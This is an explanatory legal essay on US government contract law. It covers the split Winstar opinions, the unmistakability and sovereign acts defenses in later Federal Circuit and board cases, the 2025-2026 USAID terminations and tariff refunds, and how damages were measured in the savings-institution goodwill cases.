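Breyer joined all of Souter's opinion but wrote separately to explain how he understood the unmistakability doctrine. He doubted that the Court had ever meant it to replace the ordinary rules for interpreting contracts.

Justice Breyer imagined a federal agency selling surplus oil under a contract that makes the shipment date critical. Both sides know that Congress is considering an environmental law that could prevent the shipment. The circumstances suggest that a private seller would have to pay damages if the law passed. Breyer thought the government should have to pay too, even if the contract did not unmistakably make the government bear that risk. Otherwise, buyers would be reluctant to deal with the government or would offer it less.

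Two decisions from the 1930s supported him, *Lynch* and *Perry v. United States* (1935). In *Perry*, the Supreme Court held that Congress could not override the promise in a government bond to pay in gold. The Court did not require the promise in either case to be clearer than ordinary interpretation would require. He also relied on the Tucker Act, which allows suits on implied as well as express contracts. The implied contracts enforced under the Act are real agreements that courts infer from the parties' conduct, and such agreements are seldom unmistakable.

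Breyer thought that the language about unmistakable terms may not have decided the cases in which it appears. The contracts in *Merrion* and *Cherokee Nation* did not mention the disputed power, and the statute in *Bowen* expressly reserved the right to change the rules. He added that the claimants in all three cases had alleged a broad promise not to legislate, whereas the savings institutions claimed only a promise to protect them from the consequences of legislation. He still allowed that a party's identity can matter to interpretation, and that the government may be much less likely than a private party to intend to compensate the other side for a new law.

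Rehnquist responded to this concession by arguing that if such a promise is unlikely, someone has to find as a matter of fact that the government made it. Breyer relied on Souter's plurality opinion for that finding, but Souter had treated the duty to pay as a consequence of contract law. The criticism is fair, because a promise of favorable treatment is different from a promise to pay if the treatment ends. But it matters less if damages are the normal remedy for breaking the promise of favorable treatment. Breyer would then not need a finding that the government also promised to pay, although he described its duty as holding the institutions harmless, which sounds like a promise to pay.

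### Scalia's route to the same result

Scalia agreed with Rehnquist that the unmistakability doctrine applied, but he thought the institutions had satisfied it. In his view the doctrine adds little to ordinary interpretation, because it is only a presumption about what the parties intended.

A private person who promises to do something also implicitly promises not to make it impossible. Scalia thought nobody would normally read the same implied promise into a government contract, because the government acts in too many ways, and for too many public purposes, to guarantee that none of its acts will interfere. Courts should therefore presume that the government remains free to act unless the contract clearly shows otherwise. For example, a contract for army food would not normally show that the government had promised not to pass any law that might delay the deliveries.

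Scalia concluded that the savings institutions overcame this presumption because regulation was the subject of their contracts. If the government had promised to regulate them in a certain way only for as long as it chose, he wrote, the promise would have been illusory, which in contract law means that the person making it remains free not to perform. He could not see what further assurance the institutions might have asked for, except a promise to keep the promise. Rehnquist had quoted Holmes's demand that people turn square corners when they deal with the government, and Scalia answered that they need not turn them twice.

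Rehnquist replied that there was a third possibility: the government might have promised the favorable treatment only until the law changed. That promise would still have value, since it would let a merged institution open and give it immediate benefits. Scalia accepted that short-term treatment could have value but said these contracts could not mean that. They set periods of 25 to 40 years for writing off most of the goodwill, so either the government had committed itself for those periods or it had made no commitment about the future.

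The specified periods are the best evidence for Scalia's view, but they don't quite rule out Rehnquist's. A regulator can approve a 35-year schedule on the understanding that Congress may cut it short, just as a lender can offer a 30-year rate while reserving the right to change it. An ordinary reader would expect the document to state such a right. Rehnquist thought that when the government is the promisor, the reader should instead expect the document to say if the government has given up that right. He complained that Scalia's approach treats the government like any private party as soon as it makes a promise in exchange for something of value.

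Rehnquist also argued that Scalia could not rely on the lower courts' findings, because those courts had held the unmistakability doctrine irrelevant and so had not looked for an unmistakable promise. Scalia responded that whether a promise is unmistakable is a question of law, which the Supreme Court could decide itself. He did not discuss *Bowen*, where California's right to leave Social Security was also an express term about its treatment under the law. The reservation clause in that case may explain the different result, but Scalia's opinion leaves unclear when a promise about regulation is enough without support from the surrounding facts.

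Souter saw a different weakness in Scalia's version of the doctrine. It would apply to many government contracts, but claimants could satisfy it by inference, so it would do little to keep courts from having to decide the constitutional question of when one Congress can bind another. Avoiding that question was one of the doctrine's original purposes.

Scalia dealt briefly with the remaining defenses. He thought the reserved powers doctrine had no force against a claim for damages alone, and that the statutes Souter cited gave the regulators all the authority they needed. Souter remarked in a note that Scalia's first point depends on much the same distinction between paying damages and giving up power that Scalia had criticized in the plurality opinion.

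Scalia also doubted that the sovereign acts defense added much to the unmistakability doctrine. The Supreme Court had apparently applied the defense only once, in the three-page *Horowitz* opinion, and had not mentioned it in *Lynch* or *Perry*. He would deny the defense whenever a contract clearly commits the government not to use its own acts as an excuse, which he treated as the same as taking on the risk of a change in its laws. The wording of the contract would then matter more than the nature of the later law, and courts would not have to measure how much of a statute's burden falls on the government's own contracts.

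### What Rehnquist would have kept

Rehnquist began his dissent by accusing the plurality of making sweeping changes in both doctrines. He accepted the rule he took from *Lynch*, that Congress breaches a contract and must pay damages when it repeals a statute under which the government had agreed to pay money. But he thought that when a broader regulatory law happens to defeat a contract, the government should not have to pay unless it had promised to in unmistakable terms.

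Souter answered that the distinction makes little sense to someone to whom the government has broken a promise. The government has received what it bargained for and then refused to perform, whether its obligation appears in a statute or in a contract that an agency signs. Rehnquist's distinction is still easier for a court to apply than Souter's test, because a judge can usually tell a repeal from a general regulation without estimating the effects of either. But it lets Congress pay less to get out of the same contract by writing a broader law.

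Rehnquist's dissent was mainly concerned with public money. He reasoned that countless officials have authority to make contracts, that some will make careless ones at taxpayers' expense, and that strict rules of interpretation limit the damage. The goodwill agreements illustrate the danger, since the regulators had used them to put off costs they could not meet. But the buyers had taken over real debts in return, and Congress had authorized the regulators to make such deals. A strict rule here protects taxpayers at the expense of buyers who had already saved them money, at least by the government's own estimates.

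Rehnquist would have reversed the Federal Circuit or sent the case back to it. Ginsburg agreed with him about unmistakability and the weaknesses in the two concurring opinions, but she did not join his discussion of the sovereign acts defense and wrote nothing on it herself.

### How the votes divide

Five justices (Scalia, the two who joined him, and the two dissenters) thought that the unmistakability doctrine applied to these contracts. Souter's narrower version of the doctrine therefore had only four votes, although the institutions won. A claimant who can meet Scalia's standard is safer than one who relies on the plurality's, because the four justices in the plurality would presumably also enforce a promise that is clearer than they require.

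The "substantial effect" test has even less support. Only Souter, Stevens and Breyer adopted it, because O'Connor did not join that part of the opinion, and she gave no reasons. The Federalist Society digest also counts three justices for the test, but it lists both dissenters as rejecting it, even though Ginsburg did not join that part of the dissent. Scalia did not discuss the test, but he wrote that Congress had "specifically set out to abrogate the essential bargain" of the contracts, so six justices saw FIRREA as more than a general law that accidentally affected the government's promises.

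The table sets out the votes in the U.S. Supreme Court on each proposition.

| Proposition | Justices who accepted it | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| The government broke its contracts and owes damages | Souter, Stevens, O'Connor, Breyer, Scalia, Kennedy, Thomas | 7 |
| Unmistakability does not apply, because paying for a change in the law blocks no sovereign power | Souter, Stevens, O'Connor, Breyer | 4 |
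| Unmistakability applies, and the promises satisfied it | Scalia, Kennedy, Thomas | 3 |
| Unmistakability applies, and the institutions had not satisfied it | Rehnquist, Ginsburg | 2 |
| Neither reserved powers nor express delegation defeats the claim | Souter, Stevens, O'Connor, Breyer, Scalia, Kennedy, Thomas (for different reasons) | 7 |
| FIRREA was not public and general, because it had the substantial effect of releasing the government from its own contracts | Souter, Stevens, Breyer (O'Connor did not join this part) | 3 |
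| FIRREA was a public and general act | Rehnquist (Ginsburg did not join this part) | 1 |
| Even a public and general act would not excuse the government, because it fails the ordinary test for impossibility | Souter, Stevens, O'Connor, Breyer | 4 |
| The sovereign acts defense fails where the contract clearly commits the government not to rely on its own acts | Scalia, Kennedy, Thomas | 3 |

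## When the two defenses have succeeded and failed since 1996

The Supreme Court held the government liable in *Winstar*, but no opinion on either doctrine had five votes. Most later claims of this kind have gone to the Federal Circuit on appeal from the Court of Federal Claims or a board of contract appeals (a tribunal inside the executive branch). The Federal Circuit has therefore had to decide which parts of *Winstar* to follow.

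### Which opinion the lower courts follow

In *Marks v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court told lower courts to follow the narrowest ground offered by the justices who agreed with the result of a split decision. That rule is hard to apply to *Winstar* because neither Souter's view nor Scalia's is a narrower version of the other. Souter thought the unmistakability doctrine did not apply to the goodwill contracts, while Scalia thought it applied and the contracts satisfied it.

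The Federal Circuit follows Souter's opinion on the sovereign acts defense. In *Conner Bros Construction v. Army* (2008), Judge Bryson acknowledged that only three or four justices had supported that part of the opinion, but he thought it probably came closest to the Supreme Court's position. Rehnquist would have given the government a broader defense and Scalia a narrower one, so Souter's position was in the middle. This is a sensible estimate of how the justices would have voted in other cases, but as a result, a test that only three of them fully adopted is now the law for most federal contracts.

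In *Yankee Atomic Electric Company v. The United States* (1997), Judge Clevenger of the Federal Circuit added the three concurring justices to the two dissenters and found five who thought the unmistakability doctrine could apply to any kind of contract. Dissenters would not count under *Marks*, but Clevenger did not need their votes because he also found that Souter's own test gave the same answer. In his later opinions, Bryson similarly checked whether the other justices' reasoning would have changed the result.

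The Federal Circuit also linked the two doctrines in *Centex Corporation and CTX Holding Company v. United States* (2005). Judge Bryson held that the government cannot invoke unmistakability unless it has performed a sovereign act, and that a statute aimed at the benefits of the government's own contracts is not a sovereign act. Courts in the old charter cases concentrated on what the contract surrendered, but a court now looks first at the government's later act. If Congress aimed that act at the government's own contracts, the government loses both defenses and ordinary contract law applies. If the act was general, the claimant may have to overcome both defenses.

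### A cleanup charge on users of enriched uranium

A group of utilities set up Yankee Atomic in 1954 to generate nuclear power, and from 1963 the company paid the government to enrich its uranium (separate the useful form from the rest). The contracts tied the price to the government's rates at the time of service. One signed in 1971 also capped the price at $30 per unit, subject to adjustment for labor and power costs. Both sides did what they had promised. In the 1980s the government realized that cleaning up its enrichment plants could cost more than $20 billion over 40 years, and that its prices had not allowed for this.

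In the Energy Policy Act of 1992, Congress created a cleanup fund that would receive $480 million a year for 15 years, adjusted for inflation. Taxpayers would provide at least $330 million a year. Domestic utilities would provide up to $150 million, with each utility's share based on how much of the government's uranium enrichment it had used. Yankee Atomic paid about $3 million in three annual installments and sued to get it back. The Court of Federal Claims held that the charge was an unlawful retroactive price increase, but the Federal Circuit reversed by two votes to one.

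Clevenger relied on the fact that Congress had charged the final users of enrichment, whoever had sold it to them. A utility that resold enrichment it had bought from the government owed nothing for those units, and the buyer owed the charge even if it had never signed a contract with the government. Clevenger concluded that Congress wanted to spread the cost of a problem it had discovered late, and that any effect on the government's contracts was incidental.

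Clevenger then considered whether the contracts unmistakably ruled out the charge. He required unmistakable wording because Yankee Atomic wanted the whole assessment back, which he compared to the tax rebate in Souter's example. The contracts limited the price of "enriching services" but did not mention cleanup costs or later taxes on the industry. He accepted that Congress could not deliberately charge the company more for services it had already paid for, but he did not think Congress had done that.

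Judge Mayer dissented. A seller who agrees to a fixed price normally bears any unexpected cost of performing, and he regarded the cleanup as a cost of enriching the uranium. The government had conceded that 85 percent of the assessment fell on utilities that had bought directly from it, and Yankee Atomic did not challenge the part of its own assessment that came from secondhand purchases. Mayer thought the company could not sue for breach of contracts that had ended years earlier, but that its right to the agreed price had become property, which the Fifth Amendment protects.

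Mayer's objection is strong under Souter's test. Souter asked how much of a law's impact fell on the government's own contractual obligations, and 85 percent looks substantial. Clevenger instead asked mainly what Congress was trying to do. Nott's comparison with a private seller makes Clevenger's result easier to defend, because customers of a private enrichment company could not have made it refund a federal charge. But a private company would ordinarily have had to clean up its own plants, whereas this charge relieved the government of nearly a third of its annual bill.

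### Oil leases off North Carolina

The early cases had left open what happens when a law sounds general but in practice affects only holders of government leases. Such a statute led to the Supreme Court case *Mobil Oil Exploration & Producing Southeast, Inc. v. United States* (2000). In 1981 Mobil and Marathon paid the United States $156 million for ten-year renewable leases off the North Carolina coast. The leases did not guarantee that the companies could drill, but they could apply for permits under procedures in existing statutes. One of these statutes required the Department of the Interior to approve an exploration plan within 30 days if it met the statutory standard.

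The department reviewed a draft of the plan and concluded that exploration would not significantly affect the environment. The Outer Banks Protection Act came into effect on August 18, 1990, two days before the companies submitted the final version. The act barred the department from approving any plan for at least 13 months and required a new scientific panel to report first. The department told North Carolina's governor that the plan was "approvable in all respects", but that the new law prevented approval. It never approved the plan, and Congress repealed the act in 1996.

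The Supreme Court ruled eight to one that the government had to return the money. Justice Breyer began with the terms of the leases, which were subject to existing regulations, to future conservation regulations under two named statutes, and to "all other applicable statutes and regulations". Since the parties had specified which future regulations would apply, Breyer took the last phrase to mean laws already in force. Otherwise, he wrote, the companies "would have spent $156 million to buy next to nothing".

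The government argued that the delay had not harmed the companies, because North Carolina's objection would have stopped the drilling anyway. Breyer answered that the companies wanted restitution, the return of what they had paid, not damages for lost oil. He compared them to someone who pays for a lottery ticket and never receives it. The buyer can get the money back without showing that the ticket would have won. Justice Stevens agreed that the government had broken the contract but thought a full refund was excessive. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (2000), the case then returned to the Federal Circuit, which affirmed the trial court's judgments for the companies, which had paid $78,257,565 (Mobil) and $78,255,217 (Marathon).

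The Supreme Court did not rule on the sovereign acts defense in *Mobil Oil*. The Court of Federal Claims had rejected the defense, and the government did not contest that decision in the Supreme Court, so Breyer mentioned the defense only in passing. He did not discuss unmistakability.

The decision still helps show how to read a government contract. Rehnquist and Ginsburg, the two dissenters in *Winstar*, joined an opinion that used ordinary interpretation to protect a lease from the effects of a later statute. Under a strict reading, "all other applicable statutes" might not have unmistakably excluded new ones. But the government had not disputed the companies' reading of the phrase, so the justices did not have to choose between ordinary interpretation and the stricter approach.

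### Tax deductions for buyers of failed institutions

The contract in *Centex* came from the same savings crisis as the goodwill agreements, but the benefit was a tax deduction. In December 1988, companies in the Centex group took over four failed institutions under an agreement with FSLIC, the government's deposit insurer. FSLIC promised to make up the difference whenever the group sold certain assets for less than book value. The group also expected to deduct these losses from its taxable income, even though FSLIC was reimbursing them.

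Suppose a loan had a book value of $100 and the group sold it for $60. FSLIC paid the group the $40 difference, and the group still deducted a $40 loss. At a 34 percent tax rate, the deduction saved $13.60, which the group had agreed to split equally with FSLIC. The regulators had advertised this double benefit in their request for proposals. Its generosity angered Congress within weeks, and Representative (later Senator) Charles Schumer compared the December 1988 deals to a fire sale of tax breaks.

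In 1993 Congress passed the Guarini amendment, which required buyers to count FSLIC's payments as compensation for the losses. In the example, the group would no longer have a loss to deduct. Congress called this a clarification and applied it to tax years ending on or after March 4, 1991. The group sued, and the Court of Federal Claims ruled for it.

The agreement did not expressly guarantee the deductions, so the court relied on the implied duty of good faith and fair dealing. This duty forbids each party from destroying the other's reasonable expectations about what the contract will bring. A unanimous Federal Circuit panel, in an opinion by Bryson, agreed that Congress had broken that duty and affirmed a judgment of just over $28 million.

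The government denied that Congress had aimed the amendment at its contracts, an argument Bryson called frivolous. The evidence against the government was more explicit than most claimants will find. The law affected only a small set of FSLIC agreements, and a Treasury witness testified that the department had drafted it narrowly to reach them. The chairman of the agency responsible for reducing the cost of the crisis told a Senate hearing in 1990 that the savings would be billions of dollars. In an internal memorandum that year, a Treasury official warned that many people would see the change as "a repudiation of the government's bargain".

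The harder question was whether the power to tax should make a difference. In Bryson's example, the government agreed to pay a fixed price for an aircraft carrier and later decided that the price was too high. The government could not withhold part of the price, and Congress could not get the same result by taxing the shipbuilder's profits on that one contract or removing the shipbuilder's deductions for it. Whatever its form, either law would take back part of what the government had promised to pay.

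This reasoning is persuasive but hard to reconcile with Souter's opinion. Souter had given the refund of a promised tax exemption as the standard example of a claim that needs unmistakable wording, and the Centex companies recovered the value of their lost tax benefits. Bryson answered that Souter had been thinking of general taxes. He also cited *Puerto Rico v. Russell & Co.* (1942), in which the Supreme Court rejected a supposed tax meant to recover contract costs from people whose contract exempted them from paying.

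The Court of Federal Claims found a breach in a second case about the Guarini amendment, as Newman recounts in *First Nationwide Bank v. United States* (2005). Owners of low-income apartments also benefited from the rule against targeted laws. Their mortgages let them repay early, much like the rural housing loans in *Franconia*, until Congress took that option away. In *City Line Joint Venture v. United States* (2007), the Federal Circuit rejected the government's sovereign acts defense because the legislation was "aimed at the contract rights themselves in order to nullify them".

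### A builder locked out of an army base

The Federal Circuit's 2008 decision in *Conner Bros. v. Geren* concerned a military order. In April 2000, Conner agreed to build a headquarters for the 75th Ranger Regiment at Fort Benning, Georgia. It had finished about three quarters of the work by September 11, 2001, when the regiment's commander, Colonel Joseph Votel, restricted the Rangers' compound to essential personnel and told his staff to send Conner away. Other contractors could return to the base on September 17, but Conner could not resume all its work until October 21. The Army gave it extra time to finish but refused to pay the $137,744 it claimed for 35 days of delay.

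Conner argued that Votel's order could not be public and general because Conner was the only contractor he had ordered out of the compound. Bryson disagreed, because the restrictions also kept out journalists, ordinary civilians and civilian employees of the Army who had no business with the Rangers. Votel's reasons for the order were also unrelated to the terms of the construction contract. He was worried that Conner's workers, who moved around the whole compound, would see the Rangers preparing to leave for Afghanistan, and the regiment needed one of the unfinished buildings.

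A Coca-Cola vendor and some cable television workers had entered while Conner was shut out, which seems to weaken the government's case. Votel testified that they had entered against his orders, and Bryson added that a few workers in a limited area were easier to watch than a construction crew. Bryson also compared Conner with a builder working for a private client just outside the base. If the Army had closed that site too, the client would have owed the builder for the delay only if their contract provided for it.

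The case resembles *Wilson*, the mule case, because in both a military commander acted for the public defense and not to manage a contract. The result is still hard on Conner. Bryson acknowledged that the lockout served the public and that the dispute was over whether one contractor or the taxpayers should bear its cost. He held that a public purpose is necessary for the defense but not sufficient.

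Conner also argued that the Army's promise that the facilities would be "unoccupied and vacant" during construction placed the risk of a shutdown on the government. Under Souter's approach, that promise might have defeated the impossibility defense. But Bryson refused to consider the argument because Conner had not raised it before the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals (the Board), which hears disputes over military contracts.

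The Board has dealt similarly with other restrictions on access to bases. In *Garco Construction, Inc. v. Secretary of the Army* (2017), a commander's memorandum of October 2007 limited access to an Air Force base. The Board held that the memorandum was a sovereign act and that the Air Force was not liable for damages from that date. Crowell & Moring's *“Drum” Roll* describes two appeals about COVID-19 restrictions, one over a construction project at Fort Drum, New York. The Board denied both contractors any money. It heard no live evidence because the contractors had chosen a faster procedure. In another COVID-19 case, according to LexBlog, the Board followed *Conner* because the closure affected a wider group and did not aim to relieve the government of its duties.

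A general closure does not excuse everything an agency does during it. A contractor demolishing old targets on a missile range lost access when the government tested missiles there, and complained that nobody had told it about the closures. According to PubKGroup's *Government’s Sovereign Acts Defense Lands with a Thud*, the Board accepted that the closures might be public acts but held that the duty to announce them was contractual. The same distinction might have helped Horowitz, who complained of a silk embargo that the salvage board had not told him about.

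### Mass terminations and tariffs in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Trump administration dismantled the U.S. Agency for International Development (USAID) and ended hundreds of its contracts. Federal contracts usually contain a termination for convenience clause, which often lets the government end a contract without using the sovereign acts or unmistakability defense. Under such a clause, the government pays for completed work and the costs of stopping, but not for the profit the contractor expected from the remaining work.

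The clause has limits, however. In *Danziger v. United States*, hundreds of contractors alleged that USAID had used it in bad faith or abused its discretion. PubKGroup's *COFC Holds That USAID Contractors Properly Pleaded Breach of Contract*, an account from the contractors' lawyers, reports that on April 10, 2026, the Court of Federal Claims refused to dismiss their case. The court has not found that the allegations are true, but it rejected the idea that an official's misconduct becomes immune because superiors ordered it. According to PubKGroup, the court also held that a contractor who is paid termination costs can still claim damages for an improper termination.

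That ruling does not test the sovereign acts defense, but the earlier cases suggest how the defense would fare. An order to end an agency's contracts is aimed at those contracts and reduces what the government spends on them. It seems similar to the Forest Service's decision in *Everett Plywood Corp. v. United States* (Court of Claims, 1981) to end a timber contract because it expected environmental damage. The court rejected the defense, and Bryson later described such cases as the government having a "change of heart". The government could reply that closing an agency is a wider policy decision that happens to end the agency's contracts. That reply would be more convincing if the decision also affected many people who had no contracts with the agency.

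Contractors and agencies still argue about whether particular government actions are policy or contract management. *Contract Disputes Recap* (Jacobson, 2025) lists the distinction between sovereign measures and an agency's own decisions among the lessons of three recent cases. The distinction matters for the USAID terminations because an official can use a contract clause to carry out a policy made far above the agency.

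On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court struck down a large set of tariffs that President Trump had imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The president's power to regulate imports under that statute does not include taxing them, as the National Law Review explains. On March 4, the Court of International Trade, which handles customs disputes, began the process of refunding many of the payments.

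Before that ruling, a contractor who paid the tariffs on imported parts was in much the same position as the man who sold rations to the Marine Corps in *Deming*. Everyone who imported the same goods owed the duty, so the contractor would have had to bear it unless the contract provided otherwise. Inside Government Contracts' *Tariff Takedown* (2026) notes that government contracts may contain clauses that allow price increases, and such a clause would make the sovereign acts defense irrelevant.

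The Supreme Court's ruling complicates the comparison, because the supplier in *Deming* had accepted that Congress acted lawfully. A contractor could argue that the defense protects the government's freedom to govern, which does not include collecting a tax that Congress never authorized. The better answer may be that an ordinary buyer does not owe its supplier compensation for an unlawful tax either, since the supplier would ask the customs authorities for a refund. That answer is weaker for a contractor that lost money through delays or cancelled supplies, because a refund would cover only the duty.

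### Which features predict the result

A useful question is whether the government would have acted the same way if the claimant had been working for someone else. Votel would presumably have removed any large construction crew from the compound, but Congress would have had no reason to pass the Guarini amendment without the contracts it wanted to make cheaper. The number of contractors affected is a poor guide. The defense failed for FIRREA, which applied to every savings institution, and succeeded for Votel's order, which stopped only one builder.

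The table compares five disputes on this point and two others. It includes *Casitas Municipal Water District v. United States*, which the Federal Circuit decided in 2008. The government had built a water project that the district was paying for. Almost 40 years later, a federal agency ordered the district to build a passage for endangered trout.

| Dispute | Aim of the government's act | Did the government save money? | Terms on the risk | Was the government liable? |
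|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Yankee Atomic* | To charge the final users of enriched uranium | Yes, up to $150 million a year | A price limit, with nothing on cleanup charges | No |
| *Mobil Oil* | To delay drilling off North Carolina | Not directly, since drilling could have earned it royalties | A list of applicable laws that left out new statutes | Yes, but it had dropped the sovereign acts defense |
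| *Centex* | To remove deductions from a small set of federal agreements | Yes | Nothing express, but an implied duty of good faith | Yes |
| *Casitas* | To protect an endangered fish | No, according to the trial court | Not the basis of the decision | No |
| *Conner* | To keep outsiders away from troops preparing to deploy | No | A promise of vacant buildings, which the builder raised too late | No |

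Courts are more suspicious when the government saves money at its contractors' expense, but savings do not decide the case. The clear exception to this pattern of suspicion is *Yankee Atomic*, which the government won even though it benefited financially. A lack of savings helped the government in *Casitas* and *Conner*. It would not necessarily have helped in *Mobil Oil*, where the government lost because it had promised to use a particular procedure and then replaced it.

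Contract wording matters most when it deals with later changes in the law. The oil leases did this by listing which future regulations would apply. Yankee Atomic's contract clearly limited the price but did not address new charges. Yet the Centex companies won without an express promise, because the Guarini amendment was plainly aimed at them. The wording of a promise therefore matters less against a targeted law than against a general one. Someone negotiating with the government cannot know which kind of law a later Congress will pass, so a contract that covers both is safer.

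The impossibility requirement has had less influence than Souter's opinion suggests. In his account, the government must show that its act was public and general and also meet the ordinary test for impossibility. Government lawyers have recognized this, and they argued both points in the ASBCA's *Aptim Federal Services LLC* (2022), which concerned the closure of Arnold Air Force Base during the pandemic. But Clevenger went straight from the general character of the uranium charge to unmistakability, without applying the impossibility test, and Conner lost its argument by raising it too late.

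The result in *Conner* is debatable. The sovereign acts defense is an affirmative defense, so the government has to prove it, and Conner argued that this included proving impossibility whether or not the contractor raised the issue. Bryson replied that a contractor who disputes the defense must present all its objections to the Board. His rule avoids surprises on appeal, but it makes it easy for courts to treat a public and general act as a complete excuse.

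The decisions also conflict over how much weight to give a government act's purpose and its effect. Souter looked for a substantial effect on the government's own contracts, and the government would have had difficulty winning *Yankee Atomic* under that test. Clevenger put more weight on purpose, while Bryson used evidence of both. In *Let the Government Contract*, Totman (2012) calls the Federal Circuit's decisions, including *Centex*, inconsistent and confusing. He argues that they have in effect brought bad faith, meaning an official's state of mind, into the sovereign acts defense.

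The criticism has some force. The Centex companies could quote officials who had openly discussed reducing what the agreements cost the government. A later Congress could pass a law with the same aim without stating it, and a claimant would then have to rely on the law's effects. If courts insist on proof of intent, Congress will gain more from drafting carefully than from treating its contractors fairly.

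It is also unclear how far contracting officials must stay out of the decision. In *Wilson* and *Conner*, the courts stressed that a military commander had acted, not an official responsible for the contract. But in *Orlando Helicopter Airways v. Widnall* (1995), the Federal Circuit treated a contracting officer's own stop-work order as a sovereign act, because the Department of Justice had begun investigating the contractor for fraud. The cases may be consistent, since the officer was responding to the Department's exercise of its public duty. But *Orlando* also gives agencies a way to argue that an ordinary contract decision was a sovereign act.

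Cases of government negligence are harder to classify. Jackson Kelly's *It's Good to Be King* (2012) describes a contractor that lost equipment in New Orleans during Hurricane Katrina and blamed the Army Corps of Engineers for designing and running the levees negligently. The Court of Federal Claims held that the sovereign acts defense barred the claim. Levees protect a whole city, not just one contractor's equipment, so managing them is a public function. But the missile range case shows that an agency can owe a contractor specific duties while performing such a function. A contractor that had been promised advance warning or protection for its equipment would have a better claim than one that alleges only that the government did its public work badly.

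## What the holder of a broken government promise can recover

A claimant who defeats both defenses usually wins money rather than the promised treatment, because the Tucker Act seldom lets the Court of Federal Claims order the government to perform. Souter wrote in *Winstar* that the government owed damages because Congress had barred it from "specifically honoring" its agreements, but he did not say how much it owed. The last of the savings institutions received its money in December 2015, more than 19 years after that ruling and 26 years after FIRREA.

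### Three ways to measure the loss

Courts measure the loss from a broken contract in three main ways. Expectation damages put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. Reliance damages repay what the injured party spent or lost because it trusted the promise. Restitution makes the party that broke the contract return the benefit it received.

Suppose a company pays the government $20,000 for a lease and spends another $30,000 preparing the site. It would have earned back both sums plus a $50,000 profit, but the government cancels the lease. Restitution would give the company $20,000, reliance damages $50,000, and expectation damages $100,000.

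Damages were much harder to calculate in the goodwill cases. The regulators had promised an accounting treatment that let an institution hold more loans for each dollar of real capital. The value of that treatment depended on what each institution would have done with those loans over up to 40 years.

### Glendale's award

Glendale, the California institution that took over Broward in 1981, argued for all three measures. *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, by the government's lawyers Clement, Schiffer and colleagues, describes the litigation and defends its final result. In 1999 the Court of Federal Claims awarded Glendale about $909 million, with $528 million in restitution and $381 million in reliance damages.

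The court refused expectation damages. Glendale had shrunk its assets from $25.6 billion to $14.4 billion, and it claimed the profits it would have made on the difference. But its officials had sworn to two inconsistent accounts of how they would have invested the money. According to Clement and colleagues, each account would have produced the largest claim under the conditions when it was given. The government asked the court to declare the whole claim forfeit for fraud, but the court attributed the later account to hindsight and let the claim proceed. It then found the lost profits too speculative to award.

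For restitution, the court reasoned that Glendale had relieved the government of Broward's net debts, which the court valued at $798.2 million. It subtracted the $288.4 million Glendale had gained from the deal, including a $243 million profit from selling Broward in 1994. It then added the $18.2 million Glendale had paid the government under a clause about interest rates.

The Federal Circuit rejected the restitution award in 2001. The merger had not freed the government from Broward's debts, because the government still insured the deposits and would have had to pay if the merged institution had failed. Without the merger, the government might have hired better managers and kept Broward open. Interest rates then fell, so the feared loss never occurred. The court thought the merger had given the government time, which had some value, but nobody had proved how much. It concluded that reliance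 damages gave "a firmer and more rational basis" than the alternatives (*Glendale Fed. Bank, FSB v. US*, 2001, FindLaw).

This is harsh on Glendale in one respect, because an insurer that passes a risk to someone else gains something even if the insured house never burns down. The court's stronger point is that the government passed on only part of the risk. A claimant who wants the value of that part has to prove it separately.

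The trial court reinstated the $381 million reliance award in 2002, the Federal Circuit affirmed it in August 2004, and the Supreme Court declined to review the case in 2005. That left Glendale with about 42 percent of the 1999 award. Most of the reliance award, $335.4 million, covered what the court called "wounded bank" damages, the higher interest Glendale had to pay depositors and lenders after it fell below the capital requirements in 1992.

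### When lost profits are recoverable

To recover lost profits, a claimant must prove that the parties could have foreseen the loss when they signed the contract, that the breach caused the loss, and that the amount is reasonably certain. Bryson (2005) set out these requirements for the Federal Circuit in *California Federal Bank v. United States*.

California Federal had received more than $600 million in supervisory goodwill for taking over six institutions. It claimed that FIRREA forced it to sell nearly 25,000 adjustable-rate mortgages that would have earned large profits. The court rejected that claim after a six-week trial. It found that the bank had sold a similar number of loans before the breach, and that a recession in the California property market had caused the bank to shrink. Daniel Fischel, a law professor, testified for the government that a bank that sells a loan at its market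 price loses the income but also avoids the cost of funding the loan, and the two roughly cancel out. The Federal Circuit affirmed, leaving the bank with $23 million for the cost of replacing its lost capital.

Anchor Savings Bank proved lost profits, although the Federal Circuit had in 2004 called attempts to do so in these cases "largely a waste of time and effort". Anchor had received more than $550 million in supervisory goodwill, and FIRREA left it over $300 million short of the new requirements. To avoid seizure, it sold a mortgage business, Residential Funding Corporation, to General Motors' finance company for $64.4 million in March 1990. In 1997 Anchor's successor bought another mortgage company for $351 million, which the trial court treated as a replacement for Residential Funding.

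The government argued that nobody in the early 1980s could have foreseen that Anchor would buy and then lose such a business. Bryson (2010), in *Anchor Savings Bank, FSB v. United States*, considered this test too narrow. The regulators only had to be able to foresee that a buyer would rely on its goodwill to make investments, and would have to sell them if the goodwill disappeared. The regulators had needed buyers to invest, since only earnings could replace the goodwill as it declined.

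Anchor had two advantages over California Federal. Anchor sold a whole business under threat of seizure, whereas California Federal sold the kind of loans it had always sold. Anchor's former business also kept much the same managers and plan under its new owner, so the court could estimate the loss from the business's actual results. Few claimants will have such good evidence of what would have happened without a breach.

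Restitution also worked when the benefit was cash. In 2009 the Federal Circuit upheld a $17 million award to Republic Savings for capital it had contributed. According to FindLaw's *Republic Sav. Bank, F.S.B. v. US* (2009), the court required a deduction of $4.287 million for tax benefits and allowed another for the government's own $3 million contribution. The amount was also known in *Mobil Oil*, where the companies recovered what they had paid for their leases, so restitution was easier to calculate than in *Glendale*.

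| Institution | What the courts accepted | What they refused | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glendale | Reliance: higher borrowing costs after it fell short of capital | Lost profits; restitution of Broward's net debts | $381 million |
| California Federal | Cost of replacing lost capital | Lost profits, other reliance damages and restitution | $23 million |
| Republic | Restitution of the capital it put in | A premium from a later sale | $17 million for the contribution, subject to deductions |
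| Anchor | Mainly losses from the forced sale of its mortgage business | The government's narrower test of foreseeability | $419.6 million, plus an allowance for tax |

### The total and the delay

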